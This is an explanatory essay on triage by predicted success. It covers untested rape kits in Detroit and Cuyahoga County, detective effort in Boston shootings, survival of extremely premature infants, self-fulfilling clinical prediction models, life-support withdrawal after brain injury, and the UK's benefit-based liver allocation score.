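Even if the raw gap is real, it is a much better reason to test stranger kits first than to test only stranger kits. Most kits in the backlog came from assaults by someone the victim knew. In a separate random sample of 350 Detroit kits, chosen without regard to that relationship, at least 67 of the 106 matches came from assaults by someone the victim knew. A laboratory that tested only stranger kits would have had a higher success rate among the kits it tested, but it would have missed at least 63% of the matches.

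The matches it missed would also have had some value. A match can rebut a suspect's claim that there was no sexual contact. It can also link a named person to a crime by an unknown attacker, as five of the 103 non-stranger matches did. Leaving these kits untested also weakens the database, because a later kit can't match a profile that nobody entered.

### From a match to a conviction

A DNA match is only a lead. In one Detroit case, the DNA belonged to the victim's boyfriend, not her attacker. Investigators still have to find the victim and the suspect, confirm the match with a fresh sample and persuade a prosecutor that the evidence is strong enough. By then the suspect may have died, or the legal deadline may have passed. IAPE lists 524 laboratory results that reached Cuyahoga County too late for an indictment, or formal charge. Results from reopened cases therefore probably understate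 how many were winnable when police dropped them.

By September 2016, the Cuyahoga task force had completed 2,454 investigations, one for each suspect or DNA profile, and 623 of them (25%) had led to an indictment. Courts had finished 281 cases, of which 180 ended in guilty pleas, 34 in guilty verdicts, 18 in acquittals and 49 in dismissals. Lovell and Flannery give a conviction rate of 92%, which excludes the dismissals; the rate is 76% if they are included.

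Both percentages cover only completed prosecutions. The county eventually tested about 7,000 kits. By February 2019 it had convicted 404 defendants, or one for every 17 kits. The Cuyahoga County Prosecutor's Office says more than 960 had been indicted by 2025. Detroit had convicted more than 270 people by August 2026, about one for every 42 kits.

The yield was much lower in Texas, where a 2011 law made police submit their untested kits, more than 18,000 in all. Davis and colleagues found fewer than one arrest per 100 kits and 5.5 arrests per 100 matches, at a cost of $132,000 for each case filed in court. Defenders of the original decisions could fairly cite this result. Davis and colleagues attribute the low yield partly to the cases being 8 to 23 years old, and argue that faster funding for tests and investigations would have helped.

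The age of the kits probably doesn't fully explain the difference between Cuyahoga and Texas, since most of Cuyahoga's kits dated from 1993 to 2009. The Cuyahoga task force had 22 investigators, six prosecutors and its own victim advocates, while Texas sent its matches back to local police agencies. The amount of follow-up may explain much of the difference, although the two places also counted different outcomes.

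The Cuyahoga team also investigated cases in which testing had found no DNA or no match, and more than 20% of these investigations led to an indictment. DNA was often not the only lead, since 42% of the county's case files already gave a suspect's full or partial name. *The case for “investigate all”* (Lovell, Singer and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the whole effort, covering 5,165 kits, saved the community $26.48 million, of which $9.99 million came from pursuing cases without a match. These savings depend on how many future assaults the convictions prevented, which is hard to know. The cost to law enforcement alone was $12,000 per additional conviction.

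None of these figures is a miss rate, which would require knowing how many rapes the same police forces solved in the same years. Some untested kits also came from cases that police had not dropped. In Cuyahoga County, the most common reason for not indicting someone was that the courts had already dealt with the case without the kit. The share of winnable cases must therefore be higher among the cases police had dropped than among all kits.

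### Why detectives solve more murders than non-fatal shootings

Researchers long held that detectives had little influence on whether a crime was solved. On this view, whether a case can be solved depends on whether a witness or patrol officer can identify the offender early on. Wellford and Scott (2021), in *Guest editor's introduction to this special issue on investigations*, write that some researchers concluded police should identify the cases they could solve and ignore the rest. Triage by solvability makes sense if the evidence in a case is fixed from the start.

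Case files alone are a poor test of whether detectives' effort helps solve cases. Detectives may work hardest on difficult cases, which makes effort look useless, or on promising ones, which makes it look more effective than it is. In their study of serious assaults, Wellford and Scott found less success where detectives had done more, probably because those cases were harder to solve.

*Why do gun murders have a higher clearance rate than gunshot assaults?* (Cook, Braga and colleagues, 2019) compared all 204 fatal shooting cases in Boston from 2010 to 2014 with a random sample of 231 non-fatal ones. Police put far more work into a shooting if the victim dies, but whether the victim dies depends largely on luck, and the two groups were nearly indistinguishable in their circumstances and victims. The fatal shootings were therefore much like a group chosen at random for a more thorough investigation.

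Police made an arrest in 43% of the fatal cases and 19% of the non-fatal ones. *Sustained investigative effort explains higher arrest rates*, from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, breaks this down by time. In the first two days, the arrest rate was 11% for both groups. After that, police made arrests in another 32% of the fatal cases but only 8% of the non-fatal ones.

The extra work on fatal shootings began at the scene. *Policing Gun Violence*, Cook's slides on the study, reports a median of seven interviews there in fatal cases and four in non-fatal ones. In the later investigation, the medians were two and zero. In a preliminary breakdown by motive, police made arrests in 40% of fatal gang and drug shootings and 12% of non-fatal ones. For personal disputes, of which there were fewer than 50, the rates were 67% and 56%. Cook tentatively interprets this to mean that police solve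 easy cases quickly whether or not the victim dies, and that extra effort matters for hard ones.

The comparison can't fully separate detective work from other effects of a death. Witnesses may be more willing to talk about a murder even if nobody presses them harder. Cook argues that the extra effort itself wins their cooperation, which is plausible, since eyewitnesses were central to most solved cases, both fatal and nonfatal. The study also covers only one city and counts arrests, not convictions. Still, the equal arrest rates in the first two days are strong evidence that the fatal cases were not simply easier to solve.

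### What a model would learn from these records

Suppose a police force trained a solvability model on Boston's non-fatal shootings. It would give gang and drug cases about a 12% chance of an arrest, and a threshold of 20% would drop most of them. The 12% forecast would be correct for the usual amount of work. But police solved 40% of similar shootings when the victim died, so the low score would reflect low effort rather than low solvability.

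If a police force closed every non-fatal shooting it hadn't solved within two days, it would keep 11 arrests per 100 cases and lose the eight that would have come later, a miss rate of 42%. If investigating these shootings like homicides would have led to 43 arrests per 100 cases, the miss rate is 74%.

No police force could easily give every shooting that much attention. The Boston sample covered about a quarter of the city's non-fatal shootings, so there were roughly 920 in all, and investigating them all like murders would have meant more than five times as many murder-style investigations. Some triage would still be necessary, but ranking cases by predicted success would put personal disputes ahead of gang shootings. The difference in arrest rates between fatal and non-fatal cases was 11 percentage points for disputes and 28 for gang and drug shootings. If that difference reflects effort,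 extra work would achieve more on the lower-ranked cases.

### Using AI to reopen cases

Some police forces now use AI to take on more cases instead of fewer. The police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, told Axios that his department screens out some cases because it lacks the capacity to handle them (*AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases*). The city approved a five-year, $375,000 contract for Closure, a tool that transcribes recordings, labels images and makes case files searchable. The chief says it is helping to restart cold cases and missing-person investigations involving Alaska Natives, because a new detective can learn an old file in hours instead of weeks. Police in Redmond, Washington, and Wyomissing, Pennsylvania, use a rival product, Longeye, on both cold and active cases.

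If these tools reduce the hours needed per case, a force could lower its threshold without hiring anyone. So far the evidence comes mostly from police and vendors. In Government Technology's *Can a New AI-Powered Platform Help Police Close Cases?*, Longeye's founder said the software searched 537 jail calls in a California homicide case and found what amounted to a confession. Near the end of their trial, police in El Cajon, near San Diego, had used it on only one case, with limited results. A lieutenant blamed competing priorities, not the product. Neither article reports a measured change in the share of crimes solved. A force could measure the effect by using the tool on a random half of its screened-out cases and comparing the share solved in each half.

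Such a trial should also check whether the resulting charges hold up, because a search for incriminating material can turn up things that only look incriminating. Longeye once flagged as a confession a Bible passage about confessing sins that a suspect's priest had read aloud in Spanish. Investigators listened to the recording and dismissed the flag, but a law professor quoted in the article doubts that they would always catch a subtler mistake.

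These tools are best suited to cases in which police collected more evidence than they had time to read. In many of Detroit's rape cases, police collected very little. In one sample of files from 2002 to 2005, 84% were one or two pages long and contained only the victim's initial report. Reopening such a case still takes a detective, because software can't find leads in interviews that nobody conducted.

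## Extremely premature infants: survival where hospitals treat and where they do not

A pregnancy normally lasts about 40 weeks. When a baby is born at 22 or 23 weeks, doctors and parents must choose between trying to save its life and comfort care, which keeps the baby warm and free of pain until it dies. Some hospitals nearly always try to save these babies, and others almost never do. Comparing these hospitals gives some of the best evidence from any field on cases nobody attempts, though none of it involves AI.

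Doctors withhold treatment mainly because they expect it to fail or fear that a survivor will be severely disabled, whereas the choice for minor assaults in Kent was mainly about capacity.

### Twenty-four American hospitals

Rysavy, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants*, followed 4,987 infants born before 27 weeks at 24 US hospitals between 2006 and 2011. They counted an infant as actively treated if staff gave any potentially life-saving care after birth, such as help with breathing, chest compressions or intravenous feeding. They checked how the children were doing roughly 18 to 22 months after their due dates.

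| Weeks of pregnancy | Actively treated | Survived, all infants | Survived, treated infants | Survived without severe impairment, all infants | Survived without severe impairment, treated infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22.1% | 5.1% | 23.1% | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| 23 | 71.8% | 23.6% | 33.3% | 17.9% | 25.2% |
| 24 | 97.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
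| 26 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 75.6% | 75.7% |

Every untreated infant died within a day. The average treatment rate at 22 weeks was 22%, but four hospitals treated no infants of that age, while five treated every infant born from 22 to 26 weeks. After adjustment for the characteristics of mothers and babies, the hospital of birth accounted for 71% of the variation in who received treatment at 22 weeks.

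Rysavy and colleagues found that differences between hospitals made up 13% of all the variation in survival at 22 and 23 weeks. When they added each hospital's treatment rate to their model, that share fell to 3%. Treatment rates explained 78% of the gap between hospitals in survival (calculated from unrounded figures), 75% of the gap in survival without severe impairment, and 41% of the gap in survival without moderate or severe impairment. At 25 and 26 weeks, when nearly every hospital treated every infant, treatment rates explained almost none of the gap.

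Some link between hospitals' treatment rates and survival rates was bound to appear, because all the untreated infants died. But if treatment had been futile at this age, the hospitals that treated more infants would have had no more survivors than the others.

The same data give a rough miss rate, if a winnable case means an infant who would survive with treatment. The hospitals did not treat 278 of the 357 infants born at 22 weeks, and 18 of the 357 survived. If the untreated infants had the same chance of surviving with treatment as the treated ones, about 64 of them would have lived. The hospitals then missed 64 of the 82 winnable cases, or 78%. If the untreated infants' chance was half as good, the miss rate is 64%. At 23 weeks, the same two assumptions give miss rates of 28% and 16%.

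Unlike the judge Arnold and colleagues had to imagine, who releases nearly everyone, the five hospitals that treated every infant really existed. But hospitals, like the radiologists Chan and colleagues studied, differ in skill as well as strictness, which complicates comparisons with these five. Among hospitals that treated every infant born at 24 weeks, adjusted survival ranged from 42.4% to 69.9%. The international differences are larger. *Outcomes of Preterm Infants Born at 22 to 23 Weeks' Gestation* (Isayama, Norman and colleagues, 2025) compared infants admitted to intensive care in 11 national or regional networks and found that adjusted survival ranged from roughly 9% to 64% at 22 weeks and from 16% to 80% at 23.

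### How a low survival figure sustains itself

Untreated infants born at 22 weeks always die, so they have a recorded outcome, unlike the defendants who were not released in the bail records that Lakkaraju and colleagues studied. A survival rate for all infants born at 22 weeks therefore counts the untreated ones as failures, even though nobody tried to save them.

Suppose a hospital treats one in ten infants born at 22 weeks and saves a quarter of those it treats. Its overall survival rate is 2.5%. A doctor who gives the next parents that figure is reporting accurately, but most parents who hear it will choose comfort care. The treatment rate therefore stays at one in ten, and next year's figure is again 2.5%. Parents deciding whether to treat need the survival rate with treatment, which is 25%, or somewhat less if the hospital has been picking the strongest babies.

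Rysavy and colleagues call this a "self-fulfilling" prognosis and recommend that doctors consider whether the infants counted in a statistic received treatment. Survival rates for all infants and for treated infants can differ widely even where most infants are treated. *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants* reports that 44.9% of infants born at 22 to 25 weeks in the Australian state of New South Wales between 2011 and 2019 survived for a year, compared with 64.4% of those who received active care in the delivery room.

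Rysavy and colleagues' data include 129 infants born before 22 weeks. All of them died within 12 hours, but doctors had treated only two, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether treatment could work. *Outcomes of Infants Born at 21 Weeks' Gestational Age* reports that doctors at the University of Iowa later resuscitated 17 infants born at 21 weeks, and six went home. Iowa is an exceptional centre, where 66% of the infants resuscitated at 22 weeks survived, so few other hospitals could expect the same result.

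### What happened when more hospitals tried

American hospitals have since begun treating most infants born at 22 weeks. *Increased efforts are shifting the point of viability to 22 weeks' gestation* (Bluvas, 2025) summarises a study by the epidemiologist Nansi Boghossian of nearly 60,000 births, about 86% of all US births at 22 to 25 weeks. Between 2014 and 2023, active treatment at 22 weeks rose from 28.8% to 78.6%, and survival rose from 25.7% to 41.0%. The survival figures must refer to treated infants, because a 25.7% rate among all infants in 2014 would mean that nearly nine in ten treated infants survived.

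Assuming all untreated infants died, survivors per 100 births at 22 weeks rose from about 7 to 32. More treatment alone, at the 2014 survival rate, would have raised the number to only 20. Better survival among treated infants accounts for the rest of the increase.

The success rate among attempted cases rose, even though looser triage normally lowers it by adding less promising cases. Better technology probably offset any decline in the infants' average prospects, and staff who attempt more of these cases may also get better at them. Boghossian attributes the shift partly to technology and new guidelines, and partly to publications that showed how much hospitals differed in treatment and outcomes, which would mean that these comparisons helped to break the loop.

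Newer national figures are less favourable to treatment but still show higher survival with it. Jaber, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *National Survival Rates among 22-Week Live Births in the United States*, examined 4,994 births from 2019 to 2022 and found one-year survival of 34% with active treatment and 8.6% without. The comparison is hard to interpret because an infant counted as treated only with at least two items from a list that included admission to intensive care. Babies who died before they could be admitted were therefore more likely to count as untreated, which biases the comparison in favour of treatment. Infants who received only one item also counted as untreated, which may be why some of the untreated group survived.

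More treatment does not always produce more survivors. *Twenty-five-year trends in mortality and major morbidity* describes a Saudi hospital that had no survivors at 22 weeks in 25 years, and where survival at 23 weeks fell from 61% to 6.3%. The earlier figure came from 18 infants, born when the hospital offered resuscitation only to those above 500 grams, who were more likely to survive. Some of the fall is to be expected when a hospital selects less strictly, but 6.3% is also very poor by international standards. Survival rates from Iowa would mislead a parent at that hospital.

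### Who received treatment, and how survivors fared

The treated infants in the 24-hospital study were a little bigger and older than the untreated ones. At 22 weeks, their median weight was 510 grams, compared with 484 for the untreated infants. Doctors were also more likely to treat an infant born in the last two days of a gestational week than one born earlier in it, which suggests that they and the families were rounding up. The untreated infants would therefore probably have done worse than the treated ones even with the same care.

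The difference in steroid use is harder to interpret. Steroids given to the mother before birth improve the baby's prospects. At 22 weeks, the mothers of 27.8% of treated infants had received them, compared with 4.7% for untreated infants. Some mothers may have arrived too late. But doctors who don't expect to treat a baby also have little reason to give steroids, so the difference may result from the decision not to treat. Most of the treated infants also went without steroids, so they got less than a full effort. As with the shootings in Boston, their success rate may understate what a full effort could achieve.

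Survival is also a crude measure of success. About a third of the treated 22-week infants who survived in the study were severely impaired, and about six in ten had moderate or severe impairment. Severe impairment included a cognitive score more than two standard deviations below average, severe cerebral palsy, and blindness in both eyes. Among US infants born at 22 weeks between 2020 and 2022, 24.9% survived but only 6.3% survived without severe complications, according to HealthDay's *Large Difference in Survival Seen for Preemies* (2024). Complications in the first months of life don't always lead to lasting disability, so this is not the same measure as impairment at two years.

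Parents may reasonably decline treatment on these odds. Intensive care is painful for the baby, most treated infants at 22 weeks still died, and people differ on how to weigh survival against disability. An infant whose parents made that choice with good information is not a triage error, but the miss rates above count every such infant as one. Rysavy and colleagues could not tell how much of the variation came from families' preferences and how much from hospital culture or policy. It seems unlikely, though, that families who did not want treatment happened to cluster at the four hospitals that never gave it. A refusal based on a 5% chance of survival is also not well informed when the chance with treatment is closer to 23%.

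### An accurate model that harms patients

The same loop can start when a hospital installs a prediction model, and the usual tests of the model can miss it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. Its example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the therapy has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live at least six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

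In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group live six months. Without it, 65 of the slow group and 15 of the fast group do. The model uses past records to correctly predict the survival rates with radiotherapy, 70% and 40%, and the hospital sets its threshold at 50%.

| | Treat everyone | Treat only slow-growing tumours, as the model advises | Treat only fast-growing tumours |
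|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Total alive out of 200 | 110 | 85 | 105 |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The last row gives the AUC, the standard measure of discrimination, or how well a model separates patients who survive from those who don't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

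After the hospital follows the model, 25 more patients die and the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.78. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die more often, as the model predicted, because they no longer get radiotherapy. A manager who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved. Giving radiotherapy only to the fast group would have avoided just as many courses of treatment with five additional deaths instead of 25, but the AUC would have dropped slightly.

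This choice should depend on the gain from attempting, which is the expected outcome with the attempt minus the expected outcome without it. Radiotherapy raises survival by 25 percentage points in the fast group and 5 in the slow group. The model instead predicts survival under the old policy, and in this example it ranks the two groups in the opposite order.

van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a treatment helps every group and the hospital gives it only to patients with good predicted outcomes, the AUC never falls after deployment. Whether this signals harm depends on what the hospital did before. If it had treated everyone, the AUC rises because the patients with poor prospects have lost a useful treatment. If it had treated no one, the AUC rises because the patients with good prospects have gained one. In their simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without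 any extreme treatment effects.

Their second result concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. In the example, the model was calibrated on past records, but after deployment only 15% of the patients with a 40% prediction survive, so a calibration check would detect the problem. In general, a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group of patients, its use either leaves treatment the same or changes it in a way that doesn't affect the outcome it predicts.

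This reverses the usual interpretation of a common reliability test, but calibration is still not a good warning sign in practice. Calibration also fails when a model improves care, because patients then do better than predicted. Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. In the example, the retrained model would correctly give patients with fast-growing tumours a 15% chance, which would keep them below the threshold. The policy would stay the same, and the model would pass every later calibration check.

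The proofs cover a narrow setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. Real models use many features, and hospitals have mixed practices, as in the treatment of premature infants. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. But one clear example is enough to show that good predictions after deployment can't establish that patients are better off. The researchers recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without the model, then compares the two groups' patient outcomes.

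### Withdrawing life support after brain injury

For adults with severe brain injuries, doctors and families often decide within days whether to continue life support. When they withdraw it, the patient's death can seem to confirm the prognosis, as it can after a cardiac arrest. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking life-support decisions* (2024) describes how these deaths then encourage more withdrawals.

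A study published in January 2026 by Shawn Eagle and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh tried to estimate what such patients might have lost. According to *Pitt study underscores chance for independence after severe brain injury* (Troy, 2026), the team examined more than 500 patients treated at one hospital between 2002 and 2018, and matched those whose life support ended with similar patients who stayed on it. Among those who stayed on life support and still needed round-the-clock care after three months, about 38% reached partial independence within two years. UPMC (2026), the medical system that treated the patients, defines partial independence as being able to spend at least eight hours a day independently.

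UPMC's announcement says that more than one in three critically ill patients "could have achieved partial independence" if their care had continued. This overstates the 38% figure, which covers only people who were alive and fully dependent at three months. It leaves out those who died earlier despite treatment and those who had already recovered. Early deaths are common. In an earlier matched comparison across US trauma centres, *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) found that 55% of 56 comparable patients who stayed on life support died within six months.

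Matching can also account only for what researchers recorded. If doctors saw signs of a hopeless injury that were not in the data, the patients taken off life support had worse prospects than their matches. Those patients may also have told their families that they would not want to live with severe disability. Eagle accepts that withdrawing life support is sometimes right.

The evidence on timing is more persuasive. Eagle says in UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) that patients who recover well often don't follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, but treatment is often withdrawn within the first three days. Many of these decisions therefore come before the most useful sign could have appeared. Survival also depends partly on chance, much as a premature infant's depends on the hospital of birth. John Kanter, a neurosurgeon at UPMC, told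 UPMC that survival "can depend on who is on call".

### AI and the decision to stop treatment

Doctors already have statistical calculators for these patients. The best known, IMPACT, estimates the chance of death or severe disability from information such as age, pupil response and brain scans. Its developers built it to help design clinical trials. Eagle's team found that some patients with a very poor predicted outcome later became independent.

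There seems to be no published account of a hospital routinely relying on AI to decide when to withdraw life support, but hospitals are investing in models for this purpose, according to UKrant (2025), a Dutch university newspaper. It also describes research by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Jonathan Elmer on one such model, trained with data from thousands of comatose patients.

A model of this kind learns from patients whose doctors may have stopped treatment early. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* acknowledges that its model for predicting deaths in neurological intensive care could learn past decisions to limit treatment along with biological risk. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would reduce the effect of those decisions on new predictions,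 but the model would then have little data on the patients doctors usually give up on, so its predictions for them would be based mostly on people with better prospects.

A system from Amsterdam models how intensive-care doctors weigh factors such as age, frailty and the patient's values, rather than forecasting survival (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026, *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*). It shows a doctor what colleagues would be expected to decide. This makes the reasoning visible and could restrain an unusually pessimistic doctor, but it can't correct pessimism that most of the doctors share. If it brings their decisions closer together, fewer patients will stay on life support when most doctors would withdraw it, and those patients are the main evidence on whether the majority is right.

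## Liver transplants in the UK: predicted survival, predicted benefit and appeals

In the radiotherapy example, ranking patients by gain from attempting would have saved more lives than ranking them by predicted survival. Since 2018, the UK has used a version of that gain to decide which adults are offered many of its donated livers. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe this as the first scheme they know of that offers organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit. The scheme uses conventional survival statistics, not modern AI. Livers are scarce, and NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* reports that 584 adults were on the active waiting list at the end of March 2025.

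Specialists at one of seven transplant centres first decide whether to put a patient on the national waiting list. For a non-emergency transplant, an adult needs a better than 50% predicted chance of surviving five years after the operation, so this step includes triage by predicted success. Then, when a liver becomes available, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score ranks the people on the list.

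### Getting on the waiting list

NHS Blood and Transplant, the health-service body that runs organ donation, sets out the current rules in its policy *Liver Transplantation* (2026). Doctors must select adults primarily on their risk of death without a transplant. For most chronic liver disease, this means a score of at least 49 on UKELD, a scale based on four blood tests. A score of 49 corresponds to a 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year. Patients must also meet the 50% survival requirement. Doctors must take people off the list if they recover or become too sick to benefit.

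The 50% threshold reflects scarcity, not a medical boundary. NHS Blood and Transplant notes that it may change if donor numbers do. Donor numbers could rise because NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, has recommended a procedure that restores blood flow to a donor's organs after death. Using it more widely might allow about 150 more liver transplants a year.

Actual five-year survival is well above the 50% minimum predicted for each patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *LDLT Strategy Working Group* (2019) put it at 70%, and a more recent national figure for first, non-emergency transplants is about 83%. This doesn't prove that centres turn away people with a 55% chance, because 83% is an average that includes patients with much better odds. Finding out would require outcomes for patients just above and just below the threshold. But patients refused a transplant will often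 die of liver disease, so a forecast of failure can be self-fulfilling.

Surgeons also decline livers that they expect to fail. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the scheme's first seven and a half years, 2,006 livers from brain-dead donors went through the normal sequence of offers without being accepted. A fast-track system then offered them again, and centres transplanted 777, but nobody can know how many of the other 1,229 would have worked.

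### Success, need and benefit

*Your voice matters* (2025), a guide for patients from the charity British Liver Trust, describes three goals a liver allocation scheme could pursue. It could give each liver to the person likely to live longest afterwards (success, which transplant specialists call utility), the person most likely to die without it (need), or the person whose life it would extend most (benefit). These goals can favour different people, as four invented patients show.

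| Patient | Chance of being alive in five years without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 55% | 50 |
| B | 25% | 85% | 60 |
| C | 60% | 95% | 35 |
| D | 1% | 45% | 44 |

A, B and C can all join the list. If only one liver is available, ranking by success gives it to C, ranking by need gives it to A, and ranking by benefit gives it to B. D can't join the list because 45% is below the threshold, yet D would gain more from a liver than C would. Giving livers to 100 patients like D would leave 44 more of them alive after five years than if they had no transplants, compared with 35 more for 100 patients like C.

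A success threshold can therefore exclude people whom a benefit ranking would have put ahead of others on the list. It does spare centres from monitoring patients who would rarely be offered a liver, and it protects against optimistic forecasts for very sick people. But when livers go to those who gain most, a patient with little to gain will rank low even without a threshold.

Most countries rank patients mainly by need. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives Australia as an example, and attributes the general preference for urgency partly to the difficulty of predicting survival after treatment. The British Liver Trust says that a need-based system is easy to understand and that doctors can predict fairly well who will die without a transplant. The drawback of ranking by need is that the sickest patients may not live long with their new livers. Benefit is the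 hardest goal to check, because it depends on predicting how long a patient would live with a transplant and without one, and only one of those outcomes can be observed.

### When a low chance of success should come first

The same reasoning applies outside medicine, with two additions. Some successes are worth more than others, and some attempts cost more. The general rule is to rank cases by

value of success × (chance of success with the attempt − chance without it) ÷ cost of the attempt.

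When each case uses only a small part of the budget, working down this ranking gets close to the most value the budget allows.

Suppose five hours of a detective's work would raise the chance of solving a burglary from zero to 10%. Another burglary already has a 50% chance of being solved, because the suspect is in custody and likely to confess, and twenty hours of work would raise that to 60%. Both investigations add ten percentage points, but the first takes a quarter of the time, so it should come first even though its chance of success is only a sixth as high.

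A low chance of success is never a reason to attempt a case. The rule favours a case with a low chance only if it would almost certainly fail without help, if success would be unusually valuable, or if the attempt would take few resources. When all the cases are equally valuable, need the same resources and can't succeed without help, the rule gives exactly the same ranking as predicted success. Minor assaults of similar seriousness may come fairly close to meeting these conditions, which is a point in favour of Kent's model.

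A liver transplant usually uses a whole liver, but surgeons can often split an adult's liver, giving a small part to a child and the rest to an adult. NHS Blood and Transplant notes that many children can therefore benefit with little effect on the supply for others, and accepts that a transplant may be worthwhile for some children even with a smaller chance of long-term success. Under the rule, a smaller chance of success would also be acceptable for any other attempt that uses up so little.

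### How the score treats older and younger patients

In 2014, a working group recommended ranking patients by benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the resulting score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, and another predicts how long they would live with the donor's liver. Both count only the next five years. The score is the difference between the two predictions in days, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

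The score applies to livers from brain-dead donors, after emergency patients and some other groups have had priority. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. About a quarter of the transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years used these livers.

In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh examined how a patient's age affects the score. They used the ages and blood results of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease assessed at the Scottish transplant unit since 2002, added synthetic data for the remaining inputs and calculated the score's predictions.

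| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Difference between these medians | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median of the individual differences. In both rows, the older patients are predicted to gain nearly twice as much.

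Ranking by predicted success would treat the two groups almost equally. Nearly all of the older patients' advantage comes from the prediction of survival without a transplant, which accounts for 598 of the 624 days' difference. Yet the groups were equally ill by the usual measure, with a median UKELD score of 56 in both. The researchers found that some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the normal minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60.

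Older people may well die sooner than younger people with equally severe liver disease. But the prediction of survival without a transplant is based on the weakest data. Before 2018, centres gave livers to the patients they judged most in need, so many of the sickest people left the waiting-list records when they got a transplant, and nobody could observe how long they would have lived without one. Statisticians can only partly correct for this. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in waiting-list data and limited follow-up may make the predictions of benefit less accurate.

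### What a five-year limit leaves out

The score counts at most five years (1,826 days) of survival after a transplant, and both age groups come close to this maximum. A 35-year-old who might live another 30 years with a new liver can therefore get much the same figure as a 65-year-old who might live another 12.

The older group's lead of 624 days is about 1.7 years. The younger group would gain more overall if, after the fifth year, transplants extended younger patients' lives by more than 1.7 years beyond what they added for older patients. That is plausible, given how much longer younger people usually live, but younger patients also survive longer without a transplant.

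*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who did and didn't receive transplants over a much longer period. The average gain was 4.93 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.67 for those aged 70 and over. These averages also count survival only up to a cut-off, though a later one, so they probably understate the gain for the youngest. The age groups don't match the Edinburgh ones, and the patients may have differed in other ways. Still, the large advantage for older patients seems to disappear over the longer period, though younger patients don't show a clear advantage either.

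There are good reasons for a short horizon. Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they go, and twenty-year results come from operations done twenty years ago. Counting every future year could also push older patients to the back of the queue. But the choice of five years is partly a judgement about how much survival beyond that point should count, which more accurate predictions would not settle.

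Another defence of the score is that a patient expected to live 861 days can wait for the next liver more safely than one expected to live 263. Treating the older patient first may therefore save both. This works only if the younger patient later gets a liver. New patients with higher scores keep joining the list, and the British Liver Trust says most patients get no credit for time spent waiting. A younger patient can be overtaken repeatedly until their illness gets much worse.

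### What changed after 2018

The scheme met its main aims in its first two years. Allen and colleagues found that fewer people died on the waiting list than before, that patients lived longer after joining the list, and that survival after transplant didn't get worse. The Edinburgh researchers noted that death rates on the list had become similar across age groups, so the shift of livers from younger to older patients partly corrected an earlier imbalance.

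Before the launch, Allen and colleagues had simulated rankings by need, success and benefit, using patients whose records had not been used to build the models. They compared deaths on the waiting list and total years of life, and judged ranking by benefit the best. Several of them had helped design or monitor the scheme.

Later results are less impressive. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since it began, NHS Blood and Transplant has recorded 6% to 12%, depending on the year. Within two years of joining, the figures are 9% to 14%, compared with 12% to 14% before. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of these years, and the scheme might have looked better without it.

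It is also hard to tell how much of the early improvement came from the score. Before 2018, each liver went first to a centre in the donor's region. The new scheme introduced a national list and ranking by benefit at the same time. A national list based on need might have prevented some of the same deaths.

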